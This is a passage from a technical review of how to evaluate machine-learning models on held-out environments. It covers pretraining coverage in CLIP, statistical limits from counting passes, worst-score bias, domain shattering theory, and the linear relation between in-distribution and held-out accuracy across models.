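Without renditions in training, the model was less than half as accurate on renditions and slightly more accurate on natural images. The filter had also discarded ambiguous images, but their loss does not explain the fall, because putting back renditions alone restored the accuracy (third row). The ratio between the first two models' scores on most rendition test sets stayed near 0.4 for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not close the gap.

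Some of what CLIP learned transferred to renditions, since 17.8% is far above guessing on tests with hundreds of classes. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, measured how much training on other styles contributes. They trained CLIP on sets of similar size and tested it on the same sketches. Accuracy was 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs, 30.1% after adding four other styles and 44.3% when training included sketches of the tested classes. Adding other styles therefore raised accuracy by about 11 points, and including the test environment itself raised it by another 14. Adding styles did not help with quickdraw, a set of very rough line drawings.

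Retraining is too expensive for most researchers, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make an existing CLIP model forget DomainNet, a dataset of images in six styles. They trained the model until its internal representations of DomainNet images were hard to tell from those of random noise, while continuing ordinary training on other images to preserve its general ability. Accuracy on DomainNet sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% after the ordinary training alone. But accuracy also fell by about four points on average across 33 other datasets, so the method removed more than the intended environment. On DomainNet's quickdraw images, accuracy fell to 0.3%, no better than guessing. A model that had never seen such drawings might do better than one trained to confuse them with noise, so forgetting is a rough substitute for leaving the data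 out.

### Held-out environments when the training data are secret

Experiments like these require access to the training data, which companies that sell language models often do not disclose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this blurs the line between familiar and unfamiliar test data. Outsiders can still try to build an environment that the model cannot have been trained on, by using new, private or generated data.

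Data that record events after a model's release cannot have been in its training set. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, used such data to test 13 methods for forecasting time series, six of them pretrained. All the values to be forecast dated from 2026, after the release of every pretrained model. The pretrained models clearly outperformed the others on five of seven groups of series. Their largest gains were on visits to Wikipedia pages, which made up most of the training data of one model family, TimesFM.

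To check that Wikipedia series did not suit every pretrained model, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared TimesFM with another model family, Chronos, on identical series. TimesFM's average rank was better than Chronos's by 0.53 places on the Wikipedia series and by 0.09 on the other series. The effect is modest and concerns one family and one kind of data, so familiarity is a plausible but not established explanation. Whether or not it is correct, testing on later data rules out memorised answers but does not make the environment held out, because next month's patients at a familiar hospital still come from that hospital.

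Private test sets keep exact examples out of training, but a private collection of ordinary chest X-rays may still closely resemble public ones. Scores on a private test set also become less reliable with repeated use, because developers can use each score to guide the next version of a model. Replacing the examples and limiting the number of submissions help with this second problem.

Generated data let the tester specify combinations that are rare in real data. Yu and colleagues mention Spawrious, a dataset made entirely with an image generator, as a cheap way to create new environments. However, the generator learned from existing images, possibly the same ones as the model under test. A new combination of familiar elements is a good test for a suspected shortcut, but it cannot replace a test on a type of scanner absent from both systems' training data.

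The approaches have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. A tester could use recent, unpublished images from a hospital with unusual equipment and score the model on them once. The tester would still need to say what is new about the hospital, because an outsider can't show that the training data contained nothing similar.

### When coverage is the point

A developer could reply that none of this is a fault in the model. A model that has seen millions of sketches is useful to someone who needs to classify them, and collecting varied data is a legitimate way to make a model work in more places. Yu and colleagues agree that anyone who only wants the highest test accuracy should use the strongest pretrained weights available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that, in practice, the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label some. On this view, the mistake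 is to describe the sketches as held out.

The reply is correct about the model, but it changes what the score is evidence of. CLIP's accuracy on sketches is good evidence of its accuracy on more sketches, but weak evidence of its accuracy in an environment that pretraining covered badly. Teterwak and colleagues divided the test images by how closely CLIP had matched each one to its correct label before fine-tuning, which they use as a measure of how well pretraining had prepared CLIP for that image. CLIPood scored 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the others.

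Some of that difference arises because the less well-matched images are harder. A reference model trained on examples from every environment, including the test environment, scored 91.0% on the images well matched to pretraining and 75.8% on the rest. CLIPood scored 6.3 and 18.7 points lower, but much of that shortfall came from Terra Incognita. On the other four datasets, CLIPood trailed the reference model by only 0.4 points on the well-matched images and by 7.6 points on the rest.

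Broad pretraining can also help in environments it does not cover, as the 11-point gain from pretraining on other styles in Kempf and colleagues' experiment shows. A developer can claim that benefit without calling a familiar environment new. "Not used in fine-tuning or selection; coverage in pretraining unknown" accurately describes most current tests, and a hospital with unusual scanners can see from it that the score may not apply there.

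## How many environments and examples the comparison needs

A developer who keeps three hospitals out of training and selection has three observations of how the model behaves somewhere new. Testing more patients at those hospitals makes the three accuracy estimates more precise but gives no information about a fourth hospital. The calculations below assume that the three hospitals are independent random draws from the meta-distribution, the population of hospitals where the model might be used.

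### What a run of passes shows

Suppose the developer decides in advance that the model passes at a hospital if its accuracy there is at least 0.80, and the model then passes at all m held-out hospitals. Let p be the share of hospitals in the population where the model would fail.

1. The model passes at a randomly drawn hospital with probability 1 − p.
2. It passes at all m with probability (1 − p)^m.
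3. If p were so large that this probability was below 0.05, a clean run would be very surprising, so the developer rules out those values of p.
4. The values that remain are at most 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which is the upper limit for p with 95% confidence.

The last column of the table gives the corresponding limit when the model fails at exactly one hospital.

| Held-out hospitals | Limit on the failing share, no failures | Limit on the failing share, one failure |
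|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% |

If a model passes at all m held-out hospitals, and m is more than about ten, the limit is close to 3/m. Model B passed at all three of its held-out hospitals, so the developer can say only that it would fail at fewer than 63% of hospitals. Model A failed at one of the three, so its limit is 86%.

In practice, models do sometimes fail in a large share of environments. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) count an environment as passed if the model finds at least 90% of the examples of every label in that environment. They trained ordinary ERM models on three image datasets, two of which they reduced to the three most common categories.

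| New environments | Recall for the worst label, median environment | Share of environments passed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in Camelyon17 | 0.93 | 63% |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.99 | 71% |
| Satellite images, by area and year | 0.76 | 8% |

At the median wildlife camera, the model's recall was 99% even for the worst category, yet the model failed at 29% of cameras. If 63% of environments passed, as with the Camelyon17 patients, three environments drawn at random would all pass a quarter of the time.

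Tsibulsky and colleagues raise these shares by letting the model return several labels when its prediction is uncertain. For the satellite images, one method passed in 72% of environments while returning an average of 1.10 labels. Another passed for 93% of Camelyon17 patients, but it returned an average of 1.79 labels, which means it usually gave both possible answers, "tumour" and "no tumour".

The limits in the first table apply to a model the developer chose before seeing the held-out scores. If the developer instead keeps one of 20 models because it passed everywhere, dividing the 0.05 by 20 accounts for the selection, which raises the number of clean passes needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 117.

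They also assume that the accuracy at each hospital is known, but the developer has only a score on a sample of patients. One solution is to set the pass mark above the accuracy the developer wants to show, for example by requiring a score of 0.85 to show a true accuracy of 0.80. With 100 patients per hospital, a model with a true accuracy of 0.80 scores 0.85 or higher about 13% of the time. The probability of passing at a random hospital is then at most 1 − 0.87p, and the upper limit on p after 59 passes rises only from 5.0% to 5.7%.

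Small samples do more harm by making good models fail. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 0.90 at every hospital. With 100 patients per hospital, it would have a 96% chance of scoring at least 0.85 at any one hospital, but only a 9% chance of doing so at all 59. With 1,000 patients per hospital, it would almost always score at least 0.85 at all 59.

### Two distortions in the worst score

A larger set of environments tends to give a lower worst score. To see by how much, suppose a model's error across hospitals is spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.25. The highest of m random draws from such a range lies, on average, m/(m + 1) of the way up, so the expected worst error is

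0.05 + 0.20 × m/(m + 1).

The worst error is, on average, 0.20 among three hospitals, 0.23 among ten and 0.24 among thirty. If a developer trained on thirty hospitals and held out three, the worst error would therefore be about four percentage points lower, on average, in the held-out hospitals than in the training hospitals, even though both groups came from the same population.

Sampling noise, by contrast, tends to make the worst score too low. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 0.85 at each of ten hospitals, and the developer tests it on 100 patients at each. Each score has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/100) ≈ 0.036, and the lowest of ten independent normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The expected worst score is therefore about 0.795, which is 5.5 percentage points below the true accuracy. With 1,000 patients per hospital it would be 0.833, and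 reducing the shortfall to one point would take about 3,000 patients per hospital.

Training environments usually have plenty of data and held-out environments often have little, so noise can look like a failure to generalise. If the same model were tested on 10,000 fresh patients at each of four training hospitals, its expected worst score there would be 0.846, compared with 0.795 at the ten held-out hospitals. The plot would show a five-point drop even though there is no real difference in accuracy.

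### Correcting the worst score

**Equal-sized subsamples** correct for unequal numbers of environments. If one set has N environments and the other has a smaller number k, the developer finds the worst score in every subset of k environments from the larger set and averages those scores. Model A had four training hospitals and three held-out ones. Leaving out each training hospital in turn gives worst scores of 0.94, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.95, so their average, 0.9425, is the figure to compare with the held-out worst score of 0.70. The correction is small here because the training scores are close together. Using the same number of patients at every hospital also makes the effect of noise more similar on the two axes.

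**Resampling whole environments** gives a more realistic interval for an average. The developer draws hospitals at random with replacement, keeps each one's patients together, recalculates the average and repeats this many times. For model A's held-out average of 0.85, with 1,000 patients at each hospital, resampling patients within the three hospitals gives a standard error of about 0.006, which covers only uncertainty about those three hospitals. Resampling hospitals gives 0.06, which describes uncertainty about hospitals in general, though even that is somewhat too small when there are only three.

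Resampling works badly for the worst score. No resample can contain a hospital worse than those in the study, and with three hospitals, 30% of resamples leave out the worst one. The interval can therefore extend only towards better scores, even though the risk is that an untested hospital would be worse. A limit based on the number of passes avoids this problem.

**Using separate data to find and to score the worst environment** removes the bias caused by noise. The developer splits each hospital's patients in half, uses one half to find the hospital with the lowest score, and reports that hospital's score on the other half. In the example with ten equally good hospitals, the expected result is 0.85, which is their true accuracy. The estimate is less precise, since 50 patients give a standard error of 0.05. When hospitals differ, the developer may also pick the wrong one from the first half,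 so the reported score tends to be somewhat better than the true worst.

### How many environments a learner needs

Counting passes tests a finished model. Training environments need a different calculation, because the learning algorithm has already used them to choose the model from a large set of candidates. Suppose there are K candidates, and a bad candidate is one that fails in more than a share γ of environments. The chance that a particular bad candidate passes in all n training environments is at most (1 − γ)^n, so the chance that any of them does is at most K(1 − γ)^n. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

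n ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ))/γ.

A neural network has far too many possible settings for ln K to be useful. But many of those settings pass and fail in the same environments, and only differences in which environments they pass matter here. Dwork and colleagues measure these differences with what they call the domain shattering dimension.

Given an error threshold τ and a margin α, the candidates shatter a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set into two parts, some candidate has an error below τ − α in every environment of one part and above τ in every environment of the other. Shattering two hospitals takes four candidates: one that does well at both, one only at the first, one only at the second, and one at neither. The domain shattering dimension d is the size of the largest set that the candidates can shatter. When d is high, success in some environments implies little about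 success in others.

Their learner picks the candidate with the lowest worst-environment error in training, which can work when ERM does not. In a hypothetical version of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in 19 of every 20 environments, but only 10% of the time in the other. The colour rule's average error is about 0.19, against 0.25 for the shape rule, so ERM selects colour however many environments it is trained on. A single reversed environment in training raises the colour rule's worst error to 0.90, so the worst-environment learner selects shape. It chooses wrongly only if the training set contains no reversed environment, which has a 5% chance of happening with 59 random environments.

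The main theorem assumes that some candidate has an error of at most τ − α − 2ε in every environment, and that the training data give each candidate's error in each training environment to within ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new environments where the chosen model's error exceeds τ is at most a constant times

(d log² n + log(1/δ))/n.

The proof extends the argument for K candidates:

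1. The good candidate has a low error in every training environment. The learner's choice has a worst error at least as low, apart from errors of estimation, so its true error is below τ − α in all of them.
2. For each candidate, mark an environment as failed if the error is above τ, passed if it is below τ − α, and undecided otherwise. The learner's choice has passed everywhere in training.
3. Any one candidate that fails in a large share of environments is unlikely to pass in n random ones.
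4. There may be infinitely many candidates, but a result from combinatorics shows that about n^(d log n) patterns of passes and failures are enough to represent them all on a sample of this size. This number takes the place of K, and its logarithm produces d log² n.

Ignoring logarithms, halving the share of failing environments takes about twice as many training environments.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that the bound cannot be much improved in general. They construct a population with d rare environments, in which almost every draw is instead an easy environment where all candidates are right. Each rare environment has two possible versions, and no model does well in both. A learner cannot determine the version of a rare environment it has not seen. In this construction, and for a slightly stricter error threshold, no learner can reliably keep the failing share below d/(16n). With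 d = 100, reliably meeting a 5% target therefore requires at least 125 environments.

The VC dimension is the standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible combination. Straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in every possible way, but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. Dwork and colleagues prove that the domain shattering dimension is at most a constant times the VC dimension times log(1/α), and that some families of environments reach this limit. So if a finite number of examples is enough to learn in one environment, a finite number of environments is enough to learn across them, provided the margin is positive and a good candidate exists.

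The margin matters because of a result from Tsibulsky and colleagues. Under their pass rule with no margin, linear classifiers with two or more features can shatter any number of environments, so passing in training guarantees nothing about new environments unless the developer assumes something about how environments differ. They also prove that a finite number of environments is enough if the inputs for each label follow a Gaussian distribution that differs between environments only in scale. That number grows in proportion to the number of features.

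The comparison also needs fewer environments when many of them are similar. Suppose environments fall into k kinds, and every candidate's error in any environment is within α/2 of its error in one typical environment of the same kind. Then the domain shattering dimension is at most k. A thousand hospitals with five kinds of scanner might behave like five environments if no other difference between them affected the candidates' errors.

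Developers can't get a target number from these results, because the upper bound has an unspecified constant and, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge, the dimension is generally hard to compute. The theory is more useful for explaining why one project might need five environments and another thousands.

### How many examples each environment needs

The worst-environment learner needs a reliable error estimate in every training environment, since one bad estimate can decide which model it picks. Dwork and colleagues show that it is enough for each environment to have a number of examples proportional to (VC dimension + log(n/δ))/ε², where n is the number of environments. The number required rises slightly as environments are added, because more estimates could be wrong.

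Tsibulsky and colleagues reach a similar result with two separate margins of error. The first is how far the true error in an environment may exceed the measured error, and it shrinks with more examples per environment. The second is the share of new environments that may fail, and it shrinks only with more environments.

In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) argues that each environment needs fewer examples as environments are added, following a formula of the form N ≥ a/E + b, where N is the number of examples per environment and E is the number of environments. With Zheng's illustrative constants and a target excess error of 0.1, the minimum N is about 970 for one environment, 142 for ten and 59 for a hundred, and it never falls below 50.

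The derivation wrongly assumes that one model trained on all environments fits them at least as well, on average, as separate models that each fit their own environment. The reverse is true. Suppose two environments have the same inputs, but every label is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Separate models make no errors, while any single model has an average error of one half, however much data there is. If one classifier is best in every environment, every example helps to find it, and there is no clear reason to require at least 50 examples from each environment. So the formula is not a safe guide to how much data to collect.

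Another of Zheng's inequalities does not rely on that step. Define excess error as a model's error minus that of the best possible classifier for the environment. Then

average held-out excess error ≤ average training excess error + D.

D is 2√2 times the average, over all pairs of a training and a held-out environment, of the sum of two distances. The first is between the two environments' data distributions, and the second is between their joint distributions of the best classifier's prediction and the true label. Each distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so it ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 0.83.

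Adding patients from the training hospitals does not reduce D, and its size cannot be determined from the training data. The inequality is also very conservative. Once the summed distances average 0.35, D reaches 1 and the inequality allows any error. A new scanner that made every image slightly brighter could produce distances that large without causing any mistakes.

### Measured curves

Researchers can measure directly how many environments are enough in computer games, because a program can generate as many levels as they need. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels of four multiplayer games and tested them on 100 held-out levels. They repeated the training ten times for each number of levels. The gap between training and held-out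 performance shrank considerably between one level and ten, and was close to zero at about 1,000 levels in all four games.

The gap closed because held-out performance rose and training performance tended to fall. The table gives Elo ratings for Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to take each other's flag. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of matches. The two columns come from separate sets of matches, so ratings can only be compared within a column.

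| Levels in training | Rating on a training level | Rating on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

Increasing the number of levels from 100 to 10,000 raised the held-out rating by 121 points and lowered the training rating by the same amount. Both changes narrow the gap between the two ratings, so a plot of the gap alone would make the drop in the training rating look like progress too.

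These conditions are about as favourable as possible, because the same program generated the training and held-out levels. The assumption of random draws therefore holds by design, whereas it rarely holds for hospitals. The figure of 1,000 also refers only to average performance, and a handful of levels where the agents did badly would hardly change an average over 100 levels.

One training environment can be enough if environments differ only in ways that don't matter to the task. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained language models to answer questions by searching for facts about a single fictional world. The models' scores in a newly generated world of the same size, and in another ten times larger, followed the same pattern as in the training world. The worlds have different facts but the same structure, and a model that has learned to look facts up can answer without memorising them.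 Such worlds probably have a low shattering dimension for these models.

Transfer is much weaker when the environments do not share a generator. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses five text environments that differ in background knowledge, observations and available actions. It trains a language model with reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tests it in all five. The table shows score changes, in points, for a 7-billion-parameter model.

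| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other four | Worst change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 | −2.4 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 | −9.8 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 | +1.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 | −1.6 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 |

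The average gain was 41 points in the training environment and 3 points in the other environments. Training on BabyAI lowered the average elsewhere by only 3.2 points, but it reduced the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. When results from a smaller model are included, scores were lower than before training in 12 of the 40 tests outside the training environment.

For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments, each a program that generates one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. They set aside 50 environments at random and trained language models on up to 256 of the others. Accuracy in the held-out environments rose consistently as the number of training environments increased. Because their method makes the problems harder as the model improves, the horizontal axis would need to show accuracy on a fixed set of fresh problems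 from the training environments, rather than the accuracy recorded during training.

*Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments for tool-using agents from zero to 1,978. The average score on four outside benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, and the gains were smaller after the first 500 environments. Since the benchmarks were not drawn at random from the training population, the confidence limits above do not apply to them.

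In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) treat kinds of shortcut much like environments. SpuriVerse is a set of 124 shortcuts found among GPT-4o's mistakes on questions about images. For example, a model may say it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is visible. Each shortcut comes with one real question and ten generated images. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 80% of the shortcuts, including those used for validation, and tested them on the rest. The table gives percentage accuracy on the real questions for unseen shortcuts and on ordinary questions. Guessing would answer about 41% of the full set of real shortcut questions correctly.

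| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, unseen shortcuts | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, unseen shortcuts | Llama, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| One real question per shortcut | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Ten generated images per shortcut | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

The second and third rows cover the same number of shortcuts, so the large difference between them suggests that the number of examples per shortcut also matters. Part of the difference could come from using generated images instead of real ones.

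Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading features. The improvement is large, but a model could also improve by learning to avoid obvious answers, since these are wrong on every shortcut question. That would lower its accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, and accuracy there did fall by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. The unseen shortcuts may not be very new either, since 70% of the 124 belong to two of the six categories (objects that often appear together, and one object that dominates the picture).

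Yang and colleagues also kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced different shares of the shortcuts with ordinary questions. With more shortcuts in training, accuracy rose on unseen shortcuts and fell on ordinary questions. But each added shortcut brought ten more shortcut images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more kinds of shortcut from the effect of more examples. Separating them would require changing the number of kinds while keeping the number of shortcut images fixed.

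## Training and held-out accuracy across many models

When researchers train many models on the same data and plot each one's in-distribution accuracy against its held-out accuracy, the points often lie close to a rising straight line. When they do, a model that does better at the training hospitals will usually do better at the new one too. This pattern is the best empirical reason to trust in-distribution scores. Researchers disagree about whether it reflects how models behave in new places or only how people have built their benchmarks.

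### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* reports results from more than 3,000 trained models, ranging from nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression to convolutional networks and vision transformers. The table gives some of these results. R² is the share of the variation in held-out scores that the fitted line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and FMoW is the satellite-image dataset from WILDS.

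| Training data | Held-out data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, new photographs collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, new photographs collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Images from later years, scored in the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
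| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The FMoW result shows that worst-environment accuracy can also follow a linear trend across models, although the held-out data come from the same regions as the training data and differ only in year.

Changing a model's size, regularisation or training length, or training it on as little as 1% of the data, moved it along the CIFAR-10.2 line. Extra training data therefore raised held-out accuracy by about as much as expected from the gain in in-distribution accuracy.

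The line usually lies below the diagonal, and older theory does not explain why the points fall along a line. That theory bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a distance between the two distributions, |acc_in − acc_out| ≤ d, which confines the points to a band around the diagonal. If the band is wide, the points could form a rising line, a falling line or a cloud.

### The probit scale

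The lines are much straighter when both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. An accuracy of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes 1 and 0.977 becomes 2. On ordinary axes, a straight line would have to stop or bend because accuracy cannot exceed 1, but the probit scale has no upper limit.

Suppose the line on the probit scale has a slope of 0.7 and passes through zero. A model with an in-distribution accuracy of 0.84 then has a held-out accuracy of 0.76, and one with 0.977 has 0.92. Between these two models, held-out accuracy rises by an average of 1.2 points for each point of in-distribution accuracy. Between 0.977 and 0.999, it rises by almost three. On ordinary axes, a developer might take this bend as a sign that the best models generalise differently, even though all the models are on the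 same line on the probit scale.

*Accuracy on the Line* uses a simple case to show how the accuracies of many models could fall on a line. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each training input x is yμ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. In the held-out environment, the noise has standard deviation γσ and αμ + βΔ replaces μ, where Δ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. A linear classifier predicts y as the sign of ⟨θ, x⟩, where θ has length 1.

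1. The in-distribution accuracy is Φ(⟨θ, μ⟩/σ), so on the probit scale it is ⟨θ, μ⟩/σ.
2. The held-out accuracy on the same scale is (α⟨θ, μ⟩ + β⟨θ, Δ⟩)/(γσ).
3. This equals α/γ times the in-distribution value, plus β⟨θ, Δ⟩/(γσ).
4. If θ does not depend on Δ, then ⟨θ, Δ⟩ is typically about 1/√d, which is tiny in many dimensions. All classifiers therefore lie close to one line with slope α/γ.

The argument can fail at step 4, which requires the shift to be unrelated to the differences between models. If the held-out environment changes a shortcut that some models use more than others, the extra term in step 3 is no longer small, and it differs between models.

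Mania and Sra offered another explanation, which assumes that models make similar mistakes. If a more accurate model gets right nearly everything that a less accurate one gets right, it remains more accurate in any environment with a similar mix of examples.

### Where the line breaks

Camelyon17 is the clearest exception in *Accuracy on the Line*. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had held-out accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the scatter, but strong data augmentation reduced it.

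Part of the cause may be that many patches in the test set look alike, so it contains far fewer independent examples than its size suggests. The same paper tested this idea on CIFAR-10 by replacing varied images with altered copies of a few. Doing this to the test set scattered the held-out scores much more than doing it to the training set.

Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 test images also weakened the line, to an R² of 0.44, but R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. The Gaussian theory can explain the difference. It predicts a line when the shift multiplies the whole covariance by a constant, but not when the shift changes the covariance's shape. Still, nobody could have guessed from looking at a foggy photograph and a noisy one which would give the better line, so a developer cannot assume a line for an untested shift.

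### Small drops, good rankings and effective robustness

People call a model "robust" when it has a small drop in accuracy, ranks high on a rising line or lies above the line, but these are separate properties. The invented models in the table come from a population with the fitted line given above, which has a slope of 0.7.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Drop | Held-out accuracy on the line | Height above the line |
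|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

C and E are equally close to the diagonal, but C is hardly better than guessing. D has the largest drop and the highest held-out accuracy. C and D are both on the line, and ranking them by in-distribution accuracy gives the correct order for held-out accuracy. E is five points more accurate in the held-out environment than a typical model with the same in-distribution accuracy.

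That height above the line is called effective robustness, a measure that *Accuracy on the Line* takes from Taori and colleagues (2020). If s and c are the slope and intercept of the line on the probit scale,

effective robustness of f = acc_out(f) − Φ(s Φ⁻¹(acc_in(f)) + c).

Researchers fit the line to models trained only on in-distribution data. The measure helps them tell whether a method does something that ordinary improvement would not. A hospital choosing between D and E would still prefer D if only average accuracy mattered, because D's is a point higher.

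Pretrained models are the ones most often expected to lie above the line, but results are mixed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW were more accurate in both the training and held-out environments but stayed on the line. On the wildlife camera data, they formed a separate line. One conjecture for the difference is that ImageNet shows objects from more angles than the training cameras do, whereas FMoW's satellite images are all taken from overhead.

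ImageNet networks that had no training on CIFAR-10, and only chose among its ten labels, formed another line closer to the diagonal. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from fitting CIFAR-10 too specifically. Their line was still below the diagonal, so the rest of the drop is probably due to difficulty in the sense used earlier, with the newer photographs being harder for current models.

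A model's height above the line also depends on what its pretraining data contained. A model that has seen a million sketches will lie above a line fitted to models that have seen none, for the reasons given in the section on held-out environments. When the points form a cloud, as they do on Camelyon17, there is no line to measure the height from.

Even when accuracy in the held-out environment rises linearly with accuracy in the training environment, the line is a limited guide to how models rank. An R² of 0.98 across models that range from poor to excellent does not establish which of the best two is better. The line also differs between pairs of environments, and some pairs have no linear relationship, so a line fitted at one new hospital may not hold at the next.

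### Models that gain in one place and lose in another

Colored MNIST produces a steeply falling line by design. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for falling lines in data that had not been designed to produce them, beginning with Camelyon17.

They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training. They kept all the layers fixed except the last, and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes through the data, using ten further seeds. This gave 1,000 ERM models. Then they repeated the retraining with a method designed to produce more varied models. It trains 24 copies of the last layer together and minimises

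classification loss + λ Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ,

where the sum covers every pair of copies on every training image, and ∇gᵢ shows which features copy i responds to. The penalty is high when two copies respond to the same features, so the copies spread out. That produced another 24,000 models.

For nearly all ten networks, longer retraining of the last layer was associated with higher in-distribution accuracy and lower held-out accuracy. This trend was easy to miss among the ERM models because their in-distribution accuracies differed little, but it was obvious across the much wider range covered by the varied models. In several networks, held-out accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

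The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ERM models with ten passes of retraining and put all ten networks on one plot. The points formed a vertical line because the differences between networks hid the trend within each. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, the study of 172 pairs of datasets, had reported the same vertical line on Camelyon17 and no falling lines anywhere. It compared many architectures, but different architectures often learn similar features, so they may cover only a small part of the plot.

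Choosing models by in-distribution accuracy further narrows the range of that accuracy on the plot. The Spawrious paper, which introduced the generated dataset mentioned earlier, tuned every method for in-distribution accuracy and found no correlation between in-distribution and held-out accuracy. All the methods scored 98% to 99% in distribution, a range too narrow to show a correlation.

Four of the five other datasets that Teney and colleagues tried, including Waterbirds and a collection of research papers from different years, showed falling patterns to some extent, this time with ordinary training methods. For each training run, they marked the checkpoint with the highest in-distribution accuracy and the one with the highest held-out accuracy, and pointed to a clear trade-off between the two. Choosing checkpoints this way guarantees the direction of the difference, because the checkpoint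 that is best in distribution cannot have a lower in-distribution score or a higher held-out score than the other. The evidence for a trade-off is therefore the size of the difference and the fact that it also appears between methods.

The paper does not estimate how common such cases are, and says that doing so would be difficult. It notes that the best published methods for Camelyon17 beat all of its own models on both axes. The trade-off therefore applies to the models tested, and a better method may avoid it.

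#### A shortcut that only gets noisier

The theory in the same paper shows that a shortcut can do harm even when its correlation with the target keeps the same sign. The target y is the sum of a stable feature x and noise with variance 1. The shortcut is s = y + αη, where η is independent noise with variance 1 and α differs between environments. A model that predicts y from x alone has a mean squared error of 1 in every environment.

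With α = 0.5 in training, the best linear model that uses both features predicts x + 0.8(s − x), and its squared error is 0.2. In a new environment, its error is 0.04 + 0.64α², which is 2.6 if α is 2. Compared with using x alone, the shortcut then cuts the training error by four fifths but more than doubles the held-out error. It increases the held-out error whenever α is above about 1.22. The shortcut always points in the right direction on average, but the model gives it far too much weight in the new environment.

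### Label noise and memorised mistakes

Wrong labels in the training data can also produce a falling line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on versions of Colored MNIST with different amounts of label noise, until they fitted every training label. The held-out data had no label noise and a weaker link between colour and label. When the training labels had little noise, in-distribution and held-out accuracy rose together. With more noise, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower held-out accuracy.

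They found the same on satellite images, using a version of FMoW in which the type of land use was linked to the region. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks from five architectures, varying the width, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Perfect | Rising |
| Noisy | Perfect | Falling |
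| Noisy | Imperfect, for example because training stopped early | Rising, but weaker |

All three rows had the link between region and label, so this shortcut alone did not reverse the line's slope. The slope reversed only when the data also contained wrong labels and the network memorised them.

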